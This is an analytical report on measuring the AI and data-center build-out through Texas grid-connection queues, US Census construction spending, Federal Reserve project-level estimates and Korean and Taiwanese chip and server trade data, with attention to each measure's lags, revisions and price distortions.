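The unsigned compilation *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record* (lli-radar, 2026) divides the power in use by the power in the queue and gets 0.9%. That isn't the share of requested power that developers go on to build, or completion rate, because most of the requests are less than a year old, too recent for the sites to have been built. A fairer comparison is with the queue in September 2022, which the same compilation puts at 38.1 gigawatts. The 4.4 gigawatts in use in July 2026 is 11% of that. This comparison is still crude, since some of the sites in use may have connected before 2022.

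Nobody yet has a reliable estimate of what share of the large loads requesting grid connections gets built. ERCOT created its process for connecting them only in 2022 (ERCOT, 2025). Records for power plants go back much further, and as a rule of thumb, American developers have built well under a fifth of the generating capacity they asked to connect. The share could be higher for data centers because AI companies have more money than most solar developers, or lower because data center developers are more likely to request connections for the same project in several places.

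The next table applies three illustrative sets of completion rates to the September sorting. Each set assumes higher rates for projects that have proved more.

| Tier | Requested | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base load | 66.4 GW | 40%: 26.6 GW | 60%: 39.8 GW | 80%: 53.1 GW |
| Studied load | 127.9 GW | 10%: 12.8 GW | 25%: 32.0 GW | 50%: 64.0 GW |
| Excluded | 302.2 GW | 1%: 3.0 GW | 5%: 15.1 GW | 15%: 45.3 GW |
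| Total built | 496.5 GW | 42.4 GW | 86.9 GW | 162.4 GW |
| Power drawn, at half of request | | 21 GW | 43 GW | 81 GW |

The last row accounts for sites that use less power than they asked for. In July, the approved sites in Texas drew 46% of their approved power, although that share may rise as newer sites fill up with servers.

In the middle case, 43 gigawatts running all year would use about 380 terawatt-hours. Spread evenly from 2028 to 2032, that would add about 75 terawatt-hours each year in Texas alone. The EIA expects the whole country's use to rise by 90 terawatt-hours in 2026, so this would be an enormous change for the American grid. But growth at the wartime American or recent Chinese pace would require an extra 500 terawatt-hours each year, and even the high case would add only about 140. Nearly all of the new demand would also come from computing, so even if developers built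 a third of the Texas queue, the result would be a very large AI build-out.

### When the rules move the total

Suppose companies want 40 gigawatts of grid capacity but request a connection for each project at three sites. The queue then shows 120 gigawatts. If they respond to a new deposit requirement by applying at only 1.5 sites per project on average, while the capacity they want rises to 50 gigawatts, the queue falls to 75 gigawatts. Requests have dropped by 37.5% even though demand has grown by 25%.

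Something similar happened in Texas on a larger scale. ERCOT reported that approved sites were using 3,966 megawatts in June, and by July their use had risen by 404 megawatts. The September sorting then excluded 302 gigawatts of requests, about 750 times that increase. This cut the queue of eligible requests by 61% without any customer changing its plans.

Rules can also raise the total, because developers who expect stricter conditions have a reason to apply before those conditions take effect. This might account for part of the rise in early 2026. The 75-megawatt threshold also gives developers a reason to request slightly less power. In April, ERCOT had identified 157 data centers and similar customers between 25 and 75 megawatts, and its September survey covered 214 data centers of that size. The difference could reflect avoidance of the rules, real growth or a better count.

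For these reasons, movements between stages are more informative than the headline total. ERCOT usually publishes both each month. Its July figures came out on 17 August, about two and a half weeks after the month ended. Its monthly report on power plants breaks down the queue of plants by fuel. But the public figures for large loads are totals, so an outsider can't tell whether 10 gigawatts that left one stage moved forward or was withdrawn.

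### PJM and federal reporting

PJM, the largest American grid operator, coordinates the grid in all or part of 13 states, from New Jersey to Illinois, and in Washington, D.C. It doesn't publish a customer queue like the one in Texas. Local utilities receive the requests, and each year they tell PJM how much large load they expect. PJM reviews these submissions and includes them in its annual long-term forecast, which it normally publishes in January. Its large-load figures therefore reflect the judgment of both the utilities and PJM, while the Texas total is mostly raw requests. Comparing the two directly would make demand in Texas look much larger relative to PJM's than it is.

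PJM holds auctions to secure enough generating capacity for the demand it forecasts, so overestimates cost money before anyone builds anything. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $6.3 billion of $16.4 billion in auction charges to data centers, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queue Update*. The monitor proposed a separate auction for data centers.

In October 2026 the U.S. Department of Energy pressed PJM to protect other customers from these costs, in a filing to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity markets. Howland (2026) reported in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* that the department argued for continuous tracking of whether each project enters service or is delayed, reduced or cancelled. The department wants to charge the right customers for new power plants, but the tracking would also produce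 the completion rates that analysts now have to guess.

FERC had already ordered all six grid operators under its authority to justify or change their rules on large loads. MISO, which covers much of the Midwest, responded in July with plans for a faster study process for large customers that bring their own generation. A national register of requests would be more useful for detecting a surge than these connection rules. It could match duplicate requests across state lines and show whether the applicants were data centers or factories. FERC has little authority over ERCOT, so a register that covered only the six operators would leave out most of Texas.

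## What does spending on data centers and factories show?

Construction spending is much harder to inflate than a grid connection queue, because developers pay for concrete and electricians only after deciding to build. In autumn 2026, American spending on data centers was nearly double its level a year earlier, while spending on factories was down by about a sixth.

| Type of construction | Latest month | A year earlier | Latest | Change |
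|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers | October 2026 | about $54 billion | $105.2 billion | +94% |
| Factories | September 2026 | $205.0 billion | $170.2 billion | −17% |
| Power | September 2026 | $172.5 billion | $191.7 billion | +11% |
| All nonresidential | September 2026 | $1,301.6 billion | $1,325.0 billion | +1.8% |

These figures are annual rates from the U.S. Census Bureau, and Peck reported the October figure. Factory spending fell again in October (Obando, 2026, *Construction spending spiked on data centers in October, fell for manufacturing*). Even at its record level, data center spending was less than 5% of all construction spending. Excluding data centers, private nonresidential construction spending in August was 5.9% lower than a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Spending on U.S. data center buildings hits record $85 billion annual pace*.

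### How the Census Bureau estimates spending

The U.S. Census Bureau measures the value of construction put in place, which is the value of the work builders do on a site during the month, regardless of when the project started or when the owner pays. If a builder completes $30 million of work on a $600 million data center in October, the project adds $30 million to the October figure. The total covers materials, labour, design work, the contractor's profit, and interest and taxes during construction, according to the bureau's *Definitions of Construction*.

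The U.S. Census Bureau's *Construction Spending* describes how the bureau collects its data. Each month, the bureau selects about 690 of roughly 7,400 eligible private projects from lists compiled by Dodge, a construction data company. It takes every private nonresidential project worth $100 million or more, half of those worth $10 million to $100 million, and usually a smaller share of the rest. Every month until a project is finished, it asks the owner how much work has been completed. Nearly all large data centers and chip plants should therefore be in the sample.

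But the survey is voluntary, and the response rate for private nonresidential projects was only 17.9% in 2025. The bureau estimated, or imputed, 77.8% of the data by value. For each missing answer, it multiplies the project's total cost by the share of work that responding projects of similar size did at the same age. For example, if the owner of a $1 billion data center doesn't reply in the project's sixth month, and responding projects of that size did 4% of their work in their sixth month, the bureau enters $40 million.

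The comparison group for this step depends on size and age but not on building type, so reports from hospitals can affect the estimate for a data center. A site stalled while waiting for transformers could also keep adding to the total if its owner never replies.

The bureau then raises its estimate for private nonresidential projects by 25% to allow for projects missing from Dodge's lists. It got this figure by comparing the lists with a sample of building permits. Dodge probably misses few billion-dollar data centers, so the adjustment may overstate spending on them. But because the factor is constant, it doesn't change the growth rate.

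The factory and power figures also have weaknesses. The bureau scales its factory estimates to a more detailed survey of companies' capital spending, but the latest survey year it used was 2017, before the boom in chip plants. The bureau's own study of non-response found signs that its monthly survey underestimates factory construction. The bureau relies on the scaling to correct this, but a correction based on 2017 data may be inaccurate for 2026.

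The early figures for electric and gas utilities are based on annual forecasts from bodies such as the Edison Electric Institute, a trade association. Final data can arrive a year or two later, so the 11% rise in power construction is partly a forecast of utility spending.

### What counts as a data center

The Census Bureau classifies data centers as a type of office and defines them as buildings that contain the hardware for storing, processing and transmitting digital information. NAIOP's *Diving deeper into construction spending* explains that until July 2024 the bureau published only total construction spending on private offices, so the decline in ordinary offices obscured the data-center boom. The separate data-center series now goes back to January 2014.

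Spending on data center construction includes cooling, wiring, emergency backup power, site preparation and utility connections, but excludes land, racks and servers. Power plants and transmission lines count as power construction, even if they are built to supply a data center. Construction is roughly 20% of the full cost of a data center according to estimates cited in *Data center construction spending surged in July* (Phillips, 2026), and about a third according to Epoch AI's figures.

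Our World in Data adds that the series covers only private projects and that data centers also run streaming and cloud storage. Some of the growth is therefore unrelated to AI, but the Census figures don't show how much.

None of these figures is adjusted for rising prices. Materials and other inputs for nonresidential construction cost 8.4% more in June 2026 than a year earlier, according to KPMG's *Power overtakes manufacturing* (2026). If the cost of finished buildings rose by the same percentage, the 94% increase in data-center spending would correspond to about 79% more construction, and the 17% fall in factory spending to about 23% less. This adjustment is rough, because input prices exclude labour and data centers need different materials from other nonresidential buildings. Our World in Data instead adjusts the series with the price index for new office buildings.

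Guckes and Bell (2026), in *September 2026 Data Center Report*, also found that data center costs were rising faster than floor area. Some of the difference could be inflation, and some could be heavier cooling and electrical equipment in each building. Spending would therefore overstate physical growth if prices rose, while floor area would leave out any added equipment.

### Why factories matter more

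An industrial surge could start in existing factories, but if production kept doubling, companies would have to build new ones. Sustained growth in factory construction would therefore be much better evidence of a surge than any amount of spending on data centers.

The end of a subsidised building boom helps explain the fall. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 subsidised semiconductor plants, and factory construction more than doubled between 2021 and 2024. In January 2026 Anirban Basu, ABC's chief economist, attributed the decline to the end of these very large projects and to trade policy (Construction Dive, 2026). Most of the past year's decline came in the first eight months, when factory spending fell from $205.0 billion in September 2025 to $173.6 billion in May 2026. It fell by only another 2% by September.

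The chip-plant boom would have been a false alarm for anyone watching only total factory construction. Spending grew far faster than 30% a year in 2023, but subsidies were a major cause and there was no robot workforce behind it. Now the first year of a real surge could be mistaken for a recovery from the chip-plant slump. If factory construction grew 30% from its September 2026 level, it would reach about $221 billion, only $16 billion above its September 2025 level.

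It would help to know what the new factories made. The Census Bureau classifies factories by product, with separate categories for machinery, primary metals, fabricated metals, vehicles and chemicals, and it counts chip plants under computers, electronics and electrical equipment. A surge should raise spending in most of these categories together, while another round of chip subsidies would raise it mainly in the category that includes chip plants. A rise in machinery and metals would be especially interesting because those industries grow fastest in Binder's model of an automated economy.

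Falling factory construction doesn't rule out a surge. Construction statistics count the building but not the presses, machine tools or robots inside it, so a company that filled an old car plant with robots would add very little to construction spending. The data center build-out could also be delaying other projects. Ken Simonson, chief economist of the Associated General Contractors of America, told Obando that other construction was "being held back" despite demand for data centers and power. If data centers take the available electricians and push up their wages, a manufacturer might postpone a factory it would otherwise build. Even so, by October 2026 there was no sign of the broad growth in factories that a surge would eventually require.

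### Margins of error and revisions

At the 90% confidence level that the U.S. Census Bureau uses, its standard errors imply a margin of about 1 percentage point either way for a monthly change in factory construction and 2 points for a yearly change. The fall of 17% is far outside that margin. Growth of 30% a year, or 2.2% a month, would also exceed the monthly margin, but growth of 10% a year is only 0.8% a month, so a monthly estimate could easily fail to show it.

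These intervals cover only the error from surveying a sample instead of every project. They don't cover errors in the answers or in the estimates for owners who never reply. Power construction has the smallest margin of error of any category in the release, even though its early figures are partly forecasts.

The bureau warns that a trend in one category can take eight months to establish, and that is a better guide. Over eight months, spending that grows 30% a year rises 19%, and spending that grows 10% a year rises about 6.6%. By then an analyst could be fairly sure of the faster growth, but the slower growth would still be hard to separate from a rise in prices.

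Factory construction rose in August 2026 for the first time since January, according to Contractor's *Data Center Boom Drives Nonresidential Construction Growth in August* (2026). Revised figures published in November put the rise at less than 0.1%, and private factory construction alone fell slightly.

Revisions are a larger problem for data-center spending than for total construction, where they average 0.65%. Phillips reported data-center spending of just over $75 billion for July 2026. A month later, figures in Tom's Hardware implied about $79 billion for July, an upward revision of roughly 5%.

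The estimate for October 2025 changed much more. The Real Deal's *Data center construction spending surges amid AI boom* reported about $42 billion when the figure first came out (the article misprints billion as million). Peck's figures imply that the bureau now puts it at about $54 billion, 29% higher. On the current figures, spending had passed $50 billion by October 2025, although The Real Deal's *Despite headwinds, data center construction hits record* reported in June 2026 that it first did so in April.

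Later data also changed the date when US construction spending on data centers overtook spending on ordinary offices, from the end of 2025 in Bloomberg's *Data Centers Overtake Offices in US Construction-Spending Shift* (2026) to April 2025 in Peck's data.

Much of this probably came from the annual revision. Each monthly release revises the two months before it, and the July release goes back much further. In July 2026 the bureau revised unadjusted figures back to January 2024 and seasonally adjusted ones back to January 2019, according to Engineering Inc.'s *New Data Signals Shift from Manufacturing to Digital Infrastructure* (2026). Growth over several years is therefore best calculated from a single release. Comparing the original October 2025 estimate with the latest one for October 2026 would give growth of 150% instead of 94%.

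### The 2025 shutdown

The U.S. Census Bureau collects data for about three weeks, starting the day after the month ends, which accounts for most of its usual one-month publication lag. Its *Press Release Dates for 2026 & 2027* lists 4 January 2027 as the release date for the November 2026 figures.

The 43-day federal government shutdown in autumn 2025 disrupted this schedule. October's figures came out on 21 January 2026, 82 days after the month ended instead of the usual 30 or so, and November's took even longer.

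The delayed October figures showed data-center spending up 1.2% on the month and factory construction down 0.9%, according to the Associated General Contractors of America's *Construction Spending Increases By 0.5 Percent In October*. Neither change was large. But if a surge had started that autumn, one of the main monthly sources on it would have been missing for most of the winter, and its figures would still have been subject to later revisions. Private project data could have filled some of the gap.

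### Estimates from individual projects

In *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data*, Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues (2025) at the US Federal Reserve used Dodge's records of data-center plans from 2003 to September 2025 to estimate investment before the official figures arrived. They worked out how many plans developers abandon, how long the others take to start, and how long construction lasts.

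Developers abandoned about 33% of plans, though the yearly rate ranged from roughly 20% to 45%. The plans that went ahead took an average of 11 months to reach construction, or 15 months for those worth more than $250 million. Construction took another 9 months on average, or 20 for the large projects. These records provide a completion rate, which nobody has for connection requests, but they cover a period when most data centers were much smaller. The average plan was worth $114 million between 2019 and 2022 and nearly $2 billion in the first nine months of 2025.

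The estimate of investment in month t is

I(t) = sum of V/T over all projects under construction in month t

where V is the total cost of a project and T the number of months it takes to build. A $2 billion data center would take about 21 months on their formula and contribute $97 million a month, an annual rate of about $1.2 billion. If it is still only a plan, it has a two-in-three chance of going ahead, so its expected contribution is about $0.8 billion, starting some 11 months after the plan appears. Brandsaas and colleagues ran this calculation 1,000 times, choosing at random each time which plans developers would abandon.

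The totals include computing equipment as well as buildings. On average across the simulations, investment rose from an annual rate of about $60 billion in late 2024 to $180 billion in late 2025 and $370 billion in the second quarter of 2026. For that last quarter, 90% of the simulations gave a rate between about $240 billion and $450 billion. Most of the spread came from whether a few enormous projects, such as Stargate, went ahead.

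The Census figures provide a rough check on the estimate of total data-center investment. Brandsaas and colleagues assume that buildings account for 30% of that investment, so the revised building figure of $79 billion for July 2026 implies a total of about $263 billion, well below the average estimate for the previous quarter. With the 20% share that Phillips cites, the total would be $395 billion, slightly above the estimate. Construction spending alone therefore can't show whether the estimate was right, because the total also depends on how much companies spent on servers.

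Brandsaas and colleagues also checked their method against official investment data for earlier years, and the two matched well. The match is weaker confirmation than it seems because both estimates depend on Dodge's data. The Census Bureau draws its sample from Dodge's lists, and the official investment data use the Census figures for buildings. If Dodge missed a group of projects or recorded them late, both estimates could be wrong in the same way.

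Forecasting investment further ahead requires a guess about plans that developers haven't made yet. Investment in late 2027 would be around $360 billion a year if new plans fell to a quarter of their 2024–2025 pace, and more than $900 billion a year if that pace doubled. A fall in new plans would be an early warning that the build-out was ending, but investment would take a while to fall because developers would still be building what they had already planned.

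Even the build-out in these scenarios is small relative to the whole economy. It would add 0.8 to 1.1 percentage points to American growth in 2026, before adjusting for inflation. Excluding imported equipment, which counts as other countries' output, the contribution is 0.3 to 0.5 points. Growth of 30% a year would require far larger increases in many other industries.

Applying the same method to factories would probably be more useful for detecting a surge. Plans for machinery plants and metalworks should rise well before builders start work. Brandsaas and colleagues say their approach can extend to other kinds of construction, and several of them had already used Dodge's records to study factory plans around the time of the CHIPS Act.

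### Construction starts, permits and backlogs

Construction starts come between plans and spending. They are timely but very uneven, because the data count a project's whole value in the month work begins. Guckes and Bell counted $84.1 billion of data-center starts in the first seven months of 2026, nearly three times the amount a year earlier. July accounted for only $2.7 billion, while the other six months averaged about $13.6 billion. Despite the low July figure, the Census Bureau's spending figures were still rising because builders were working on projects started in earlier months. A total over six or twelve months is much more informative than a single month's figure.

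Permits can appear earlier than starts, as they did for the gas plant at Abilene. But the Census Bureau's monthly permit statistics cover only housing. An analyst who wants permits for factories has to collect them from local governments, which use different forms and categories, or buy the data from a company that collects them. Some areas don't require building permits. Permits are therefore better for following a particular site than for measuring national growth.

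A contractor's backlog is the work it has signed up for but not yet done, usually expressed in months. A firm that does $120 million of work a year and has $90 million under contract has a backlog of nine months. ABC surveys its members about their backlogs every month, and Contractor's *Nonresidential Construction Spending Shows Mixed Trends Amid Data Center Boom* (2026) reported that data centers were driving backlogs as well as spending in the summer of 2026. Backlogs can mislead because they also grow when contractors work more slowly. If the same firm lost a third of its electricians and could do only $80 million of work a year, the same $90 million of work would last 13.5 months.

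Surveys of contractors' expectations don't have that problem, although they measure opinion. At the start of 2026, members of the Associated General Contractors widely expected more data-center and power work but had subdued expectations for every other kind of project. More members expected a decline than an increase in work on schools, universities, hotels, offices and shops.

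## What do imports of chips and servers show?

Factories abroad make most of the servers in American AI data centers and the chips inside them, so trade statistics cover much of what construction statistics miss. Some trade statistics also come out much sooner. South Korea, for example, published its November 2026 export figures on 1 December. Exports had doubled from a year earlier to $121.6 billion, and chip exports had risen 265%, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea November exports double to record on chip boom* (2026).

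But most of the increase in the value of Korean chips came from higher prices, and the growth is concentrated in data-center hardware. Trade data are therefore a good guide to the AI build-out, but so far they show much less about industry as a whole.

### How customs offices record a chip

A company that moves goods across a border files a declaration that lists a customs code, a value, a quantity and a country. The first six digits of the code mean the same thing almost everywhere, and each country adds its own digits.

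| Code | Contents | AI hardware it catches |
|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | Processing units for computers | Most servers, with the AI chips already inside |
| 8471.80 | Other computer units | Some graphics and AI cards |
| 8473.30 | Computer parts and accessories | Boards that carry AI chips, memory modules |
| 8542.31 | Processors and controllers | AI chips shipped on their own |
| 8542.32 | Memory chips | Working memory and flash memory |
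| 8523.51 | Solid-state storage | Drives built from flash memory |

None of these codes is specific to AI. The six-digit code 8542.31 covers both a processor worth tens of thousands of dollars and the controller in a washing machine. Quantities don't help much either. If a country imports 10,000 servers for $100 million one year and 9,000 for $900 million the next, it has bought fewer machines but probably a lot more computing power.

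The country on a customs declaration can also be misleading. Importing countries usually record the country of origin, where a factory last changed the product substantially. Exporting countries record the destination, as far as the exporter knows it. Two countries' figures can therefore disagree because of re-exports, goods that pass through a country almost unchanged.

Korean and Taiwanese figures for October 2026 suggest that some Korean memory reaches Taiwan through Hong Kong or another hub. Taiwan imported $68.9 billion of goods that month, and 18.9% of that, about $13 billion, came from South Korea, according to UDN's *10月出口創紀錄寫5大亮點 連36紅為史上最長成長週期*. But South Korea recorded only $7.6 billion of technology exports to Taiwan, according to 김's *10월 ICT 수출 202% 폭증한 703억달러 '역대 최대'…반도체가 80% 차지*. Chemicals and other goods explain some of the difference. Much of the rest could be memory shipped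 through a hub, which Taiwan would still count as Korean.

Adding up different countries' exports also counts the same parts several times. Suppose a Korean company sells $1,000 of memory to Taiwan, a Taiwanese company builds it into a $4,000 AI module and ships that to Mexico, and a Mexican plant puts the module in a $5,000 server for an American buyer. The three countries' exports add up to $10,000, but the buyer has received a $5,000 server.

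### Why AI chips arrive as servers

Customs offices classify goods by the form in which they cross the border. An AI chip designed by an American company and made in Taiwan usually reaches the United States inside a finished server, so American statistics record it as part of a computer. American figures for semiconductor imports therefore leave out most of the AI chips entering the country.

*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026), a study for the Bank of Italy, found that American server imports in the first nine months of 2025 were worth almost twice as much as a year earlier. By its approximate measure, the servers came largely from Mexico and Vietnam, and Mexico's exports of AI-related products are now comparable to its exports of car parts.

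Taiwan is also a major supplier, both directly and through Taiwanese companies' plants abroad. *AI需求帶動科技產品出口 台灣10月貿易總額創歷史新高* (何, 2026) reports that Taiwan exported a record $32.9 billion of goods to the United States in October 2026, or 34% of its exports. American customers placed orders worth $49.6 billion with Taiwanese companies that month, according to UDN's *10月外銷訂單創紀錄！主因是這國AI太強勁所帶動 年底前有機會再創高*. The orders exceed the exports by almost $17 billion, partly because the companies deliver some orders in later months, and partly because they fill others from factories in Mexico and elsewhere, whose shipments do not pass through Taiwanese customs.

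Chips usually arrive in the United States inside servers, but Korean memory is an exception. South Korea's chip exports to the United States reached $10.3 billion in October 2026, up 734% from a year earlier, compared with $7.3 billion to Taiwan. American memory imports are therefore becoming more informative, but they still don't show how many AI processors arrive.

### How soon the figures appear

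| Figures | Usual lag | Latest period | Value | Change in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean exports, first 20 days | 1 to 3 days | 1–20 November 2026 | $77.4 billion | More than doubled |
| Korean exports, full month | 1 day | November 2026 | $121.6 billion | +100.2% |
| Taiwanese exports | 8 or 9 days | October 2026 | $96.8 billion | +58.9% |
| Taiwanese export orders | About 20 days | October 2026 | $123.8 billion | +78.3% |

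South Korea also publishes trade figures for the first ten days of each month, usually on the 11th. These are the fastest national trade data for this purpose, but they are among the noisiest because the period has only about seven working days, so one public holiday can change the total by about 14%.

The 20-day figures are better, but they can understate the full month because shipments bunch at the end. South Korea exported an average of $4.84 billion per working day in the first 20 days of November, according to The Korea Times' *Exports more than double in 1st 20 days of November* (2026). At that rate, the month's 23 working days would have produced about $111 billion, $10 billion below the actual total. Comparing the first 20 days with the same period a year earlier is safer than projecting a monthly total.

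Taiwan's export figures take a little longer. September's came out on 8 October, according to Focus Taiwan's *September exports hit record monthly high, extend growth to 35 months* (2026). Listed Taiwanese companies, including the chipmaker TSMC and server makers such as Foxconn and Quanta, must publish each month's revenue by the 10th of the following month. Their revenue includes sales by foreign subsidiaries, so it can include sales of servers shipped from a Mexican plant to Texas without passing through Taiwan. But it also includes phones, laptops and much else, and the companies report it in Taiwan dollars, so exchange rates can noticeably affect growth figures. Taiwan's October exports, for example, rose 58.9% in US dollars but 66.6% in Taiwan dollars, according to NOWnews' *創歷史新高！台灣10月出口首破900億美元 AI需求帶旺電子業* (2026).

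Export orders are published later but give an earlier indication of future shipments, since customers order servers before factories ship them. They are hard to predict, even for the ministry that collects them. October's orders exceeded the top of its forecast by $7.9 billion, according to *10月外銷訂單金額1238億美元再創新高 11月利空不斷仍看旺* (鍾, 2026). UDN's *外銷訂單連21紅 10月金額1,238億美元、年增78%雙創新高* (2026) reports that the ministry expects $115 billion to $118.7 billion for November, less than in October but still about 60% more than a year earlier.

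South Korean export data run ahead of American import data for two reasons. The United States normally publishes its full monthly trade report about five weeks after the month ends, and the advance totals for goods that it releases about a week earlier are not broken down by customs code. By the time American figures show a jump in server imports, South Korea has usually published at least one more month of export data. The memory in those servers also left South Korea some weeks before the servers reached an American port.

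### Is the growth spreading beyond computing?

Taiwan's exports of computing, communications and audio-visual equipment rose 73% in the year to October 2026, to $47.6 billion. Exports of servers and graphics cards both set records. Exports of electronic components, which include chips, rose 61% to $32.7 billion. Together, these two groups made up 83% of Taiwan's total exports.

Exports outside electronics grew by 25.7%. Machinery exports rose 35.5%, mainly because chipmakers were buying equipment to expand production. Exports of basic metals and metal products also rose by more than a third, while world raw material prices were rising sharply. Over the first ten months of the year, exports outside electronics grew by a more ordinary 12.6%. Without the effects of higher prices and chipmakers' demand, their growth could be small.

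South Korea's exports other than chips rose 35% in the year to November, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI demand drives South Korean exports to record*. But this figure includes computers, which rose 410%. In October, storage drives made up $5.6 billion of the $6.0 billion in computer and peripheral exports, and data centers were driving demand for them. Without chips and computers, November exports rose about 22%. Among the remaining goods, exports of petroleum products grew, with oil above $110 a barrel in October, while car exports fell 2.8%.

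The Bank of Korea, the country's central bank, found a similar concentration over a longer period. It attributed about 77% of the increase in exports between 2023 and the year to June 2026 to four memory-related products, according to *Korea's chip export boom increasingly reliant on US-led supply chain* (The Korea Times, 2026). An industrial surge should eventually increase trade in machinery, metals, motors and vehicles unrelated to chips or data centers, but in late 2026 the strongest growth was still in the supply chain for AI computing.

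### More chips or more expensive chips?

Memory has become much more expensive because AI data centers need more of it than factories can supply. The standard contract price of an 8-gigabit chip of DRAM, a computer's working memory, was $27.50 in October 2026, up 293% in a year. The price of flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off, rose 603%. These figures come from 박 (2026), *반도체 수출 259% 폭증…10월 ICT 수출 703억 달러 '역대 최대'*.

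To find out how much of the growth in exports was physical, it's necessary to remove the price rise, which economists call deflating. The formula is

volume growth = (1 + value growth) / (1 + price growth) − 1

The value of South Korea's chip exports rose 259.4% in the year to October. The Bank of Korea put the rise in chip export prices at 159.8%, according to HeadTopics' *한국은행, 10월 수입물가 1.8% 하락·수출물가 반등 발표*. The volume of chip exports therefore rose by about 38% (3.594 / 2.598 ≈ 1.38).

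| | October 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of chip exports | $15.7 billion | $56.5 billion |
| Price index (October 2025 = 100) | 100 | 259.8 |
| Value at October 2025 prices | $15.7 billion | $21.7 billion |

The value of exports rose by $40.8 billion. At the old prices, the additional chips would have been worth only $6 billion.

The 38% growth in volume is an estimate. The export values are in dollars, so if the price index is in won, it understates the rise in dollar prices, because the won strengthened over the year. *10월 수출물가 상승 전환⋯환율·유가 하락에 수입물가 ↓* (홍, 2026) reports that South Korean export prices as a whole rose 36.7% in won but 45.5% in contract currencies. A correction of that size would reduce the estimate to about 30%.

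Other evidence suggests that 38% is too low. The Bank of Korea publishes a volume index for exports of computers, electronics and optical equipment, a group in which chips are by far the largest item. The index rose 51.2%, while the value of the same exports rose 214.8% (박, 2026, *10월 수출물량 43.9% 급증…반도체 호조에 증가율 역대 최고*). These figures imply that prices slightly more than doubled. By either method, prices rose more than volumes, but volume growth of 30% to 50% is still very fast for an industry this large.

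Estimates of growth in chip volumes depend heavily on the price used to deflate trade values. South Korea's memory exports rose 360% in value. Deflating them with the DRAM contract price gives volume growth of only 17%, and using the flash price gives a fall of 35%. Neither result is credible, because contract prices cover a few standard products, and manufacturers sell high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM that sits beside an AI processor, on different terms. An index that covers a wide range of exported chips is a much better deflator.

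Slower price growth can also make a healthy build-out look as if it were collapsing. Korean chip export prices rose 14.1% in the third quarter of 2026, about a third of the rate in each of the previous two quarters, according to Edaily's *반도체값 숨고르기…상승률 3분의 1로 둔화* (2026). If prices stopped rising and volumes kept growing by 38% a year, growth in the value of exports would fall from 259% to 38% within twelve months, even though factories would be shipping more chips than ever.

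Price rises are themselves useful evidence. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a US Federal Reserve note, recommends Korean chip export prices as a guide to the cost of building AI systems, because Samsung and SK Hynix supply about 70% of the world's DRAM. When demand runs into a shortage, we would expect a large rise in price and a smaller rise in volume. During a surge, the prices of scarce machines could jump in the same way, well before factories could make many more of them.

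### Holidays, tariffs and detours

South Korea's autumn holiday, Chuseok, fell in October in 2025 but in September in 2026. October 2026 therefore had 22 working days, two more than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *South Korea's October Exports Rise 93.7% as Chip Shipments Surge* (2026). The Straits Times' *South Korea exports extend robust growth on AI-fuelled chip boom* (2026) reports that total exports rose 93.7%, or 76.1% after adjusting for working days. In October 2025, the holiday had reduced export growth, which ING's *South Korean exports unexpectedly rose in October, driven by chips and ships* (2025) put at 3.6% before the adjustment and 14.0% per working day.

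The extra working days also account for part of a record rise in total exports. The volume of all Korean exports grew 43.9% in the year to October 2026, the fastest growth the Bank of Korea has ever measured, after 20.1% in July, 25.9% in August and 32.2% in September, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's export volume surges at record pace in October* (2026). If the extra days raised volumes in proportion, October's growth would have been about 31% without them. September had fewer working days than a year earlier, so the average of the two months, about 38%, is a fairer figure. Growth did speed up in the autumn, but less abruptly than the October figure suggests.

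Front-running, or buying early to avoid an expected tariff or restriction, causes larger distortions. American imports of computers and peripherals grew at annualized rates of 236%, 47% and 24% in the first three quarters of 2025, according to Carpinelli and colleagues. Investment in the same kind of equipment grew at 104%, 62% and 46%. The rates are easier to compare when converted to growth within each quarter.

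| Quarter of 2025 | Growth in imports | Growth in investment |
|---|---|---|
| First | 35% | 19% |
| Second | 10% | 13% |
| Third | 6% | 10% |
| All three together | 57% | 48% |

Imports jumped ahead of investment just before the Trump administration announced broad tariffs in April, and then grew more slowly than investment. This pattern is consistent with companies importing early to avoid the tariffs, though some servers may have sat in warehouses until their data centers were ready. The first quarter alone would have greatly exaggerated the trend, but over nine months the two series are fairly close.

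The administration exempted computers and chips from most of those tariffs in April 2025 but kept open the possibility of separate duties on semiconductors, so importers had a reason to buy early for much longer. But buying early only moves purchases forward, and a slump should follow while buyers use up their stocks. Taiwan's exports had grown year on year for 36 consecutive months by October 2026, so early buying can't be the main cause of the boom.

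US restrictions on sales of advanced AI chips to China give some buyers a reason to order through another country. Taiwan's exports to Southeast Asia rose 83.8% in the year to October 2026, while its exports to China and Hong Kong rose 42.9%. Beatrice Tsai, who heads the finance ministry's statistics department, attributes the shift in export markets to demand for AI and to supply chains moving because of US-China tension. Some of the chips could also be going on to China, but the totals don't show how many. Comparing a country's trade figures with those of its trading partners (mirror data) can help, though smuggled chips may appear in neither.

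Total exports from Taiwan and South Korea are more useful for detecting a surge than exports to a particular country, because a server that goes to Malaysia instead of Arizona still counts once in Taiwan's total.

Large orders also make monthly figures uneven. South Korea's technology exports to the United States rose from $9.5 billion in August 2026 to $15.2 billion in September, then barely changed in October. One big project can account for a noticeable part of such a change. Epoch AI estimates that the computing hardware for a one-gigawatt data center costs $30 billion. If all of it came from Taiwan over six months, it would add $5 billion a month, equal to 15% of Taiwan's October exports to the United States. A three-month average smooths out some of the unevenness.

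### Why imported servers add little to American output at first

Gross domestic product (GDP) measures what a country produces. Statisticians calculate it by adding consumption, investment, government spending and exports, then subtracting imports. An imported server counts as both investment and an import, so the two entries cancel out.

According to Carpinelli and colleagues, a rack of 72 AI chips costs about $4.5 million to deploy, including its share of the building, power and cooling. The rack itself accounts for about two thirds of that. If the rack is imported and everything else is American, investment rises by $4.5 million, imports rise by $3 million, and GDP rises by $1.5 million.

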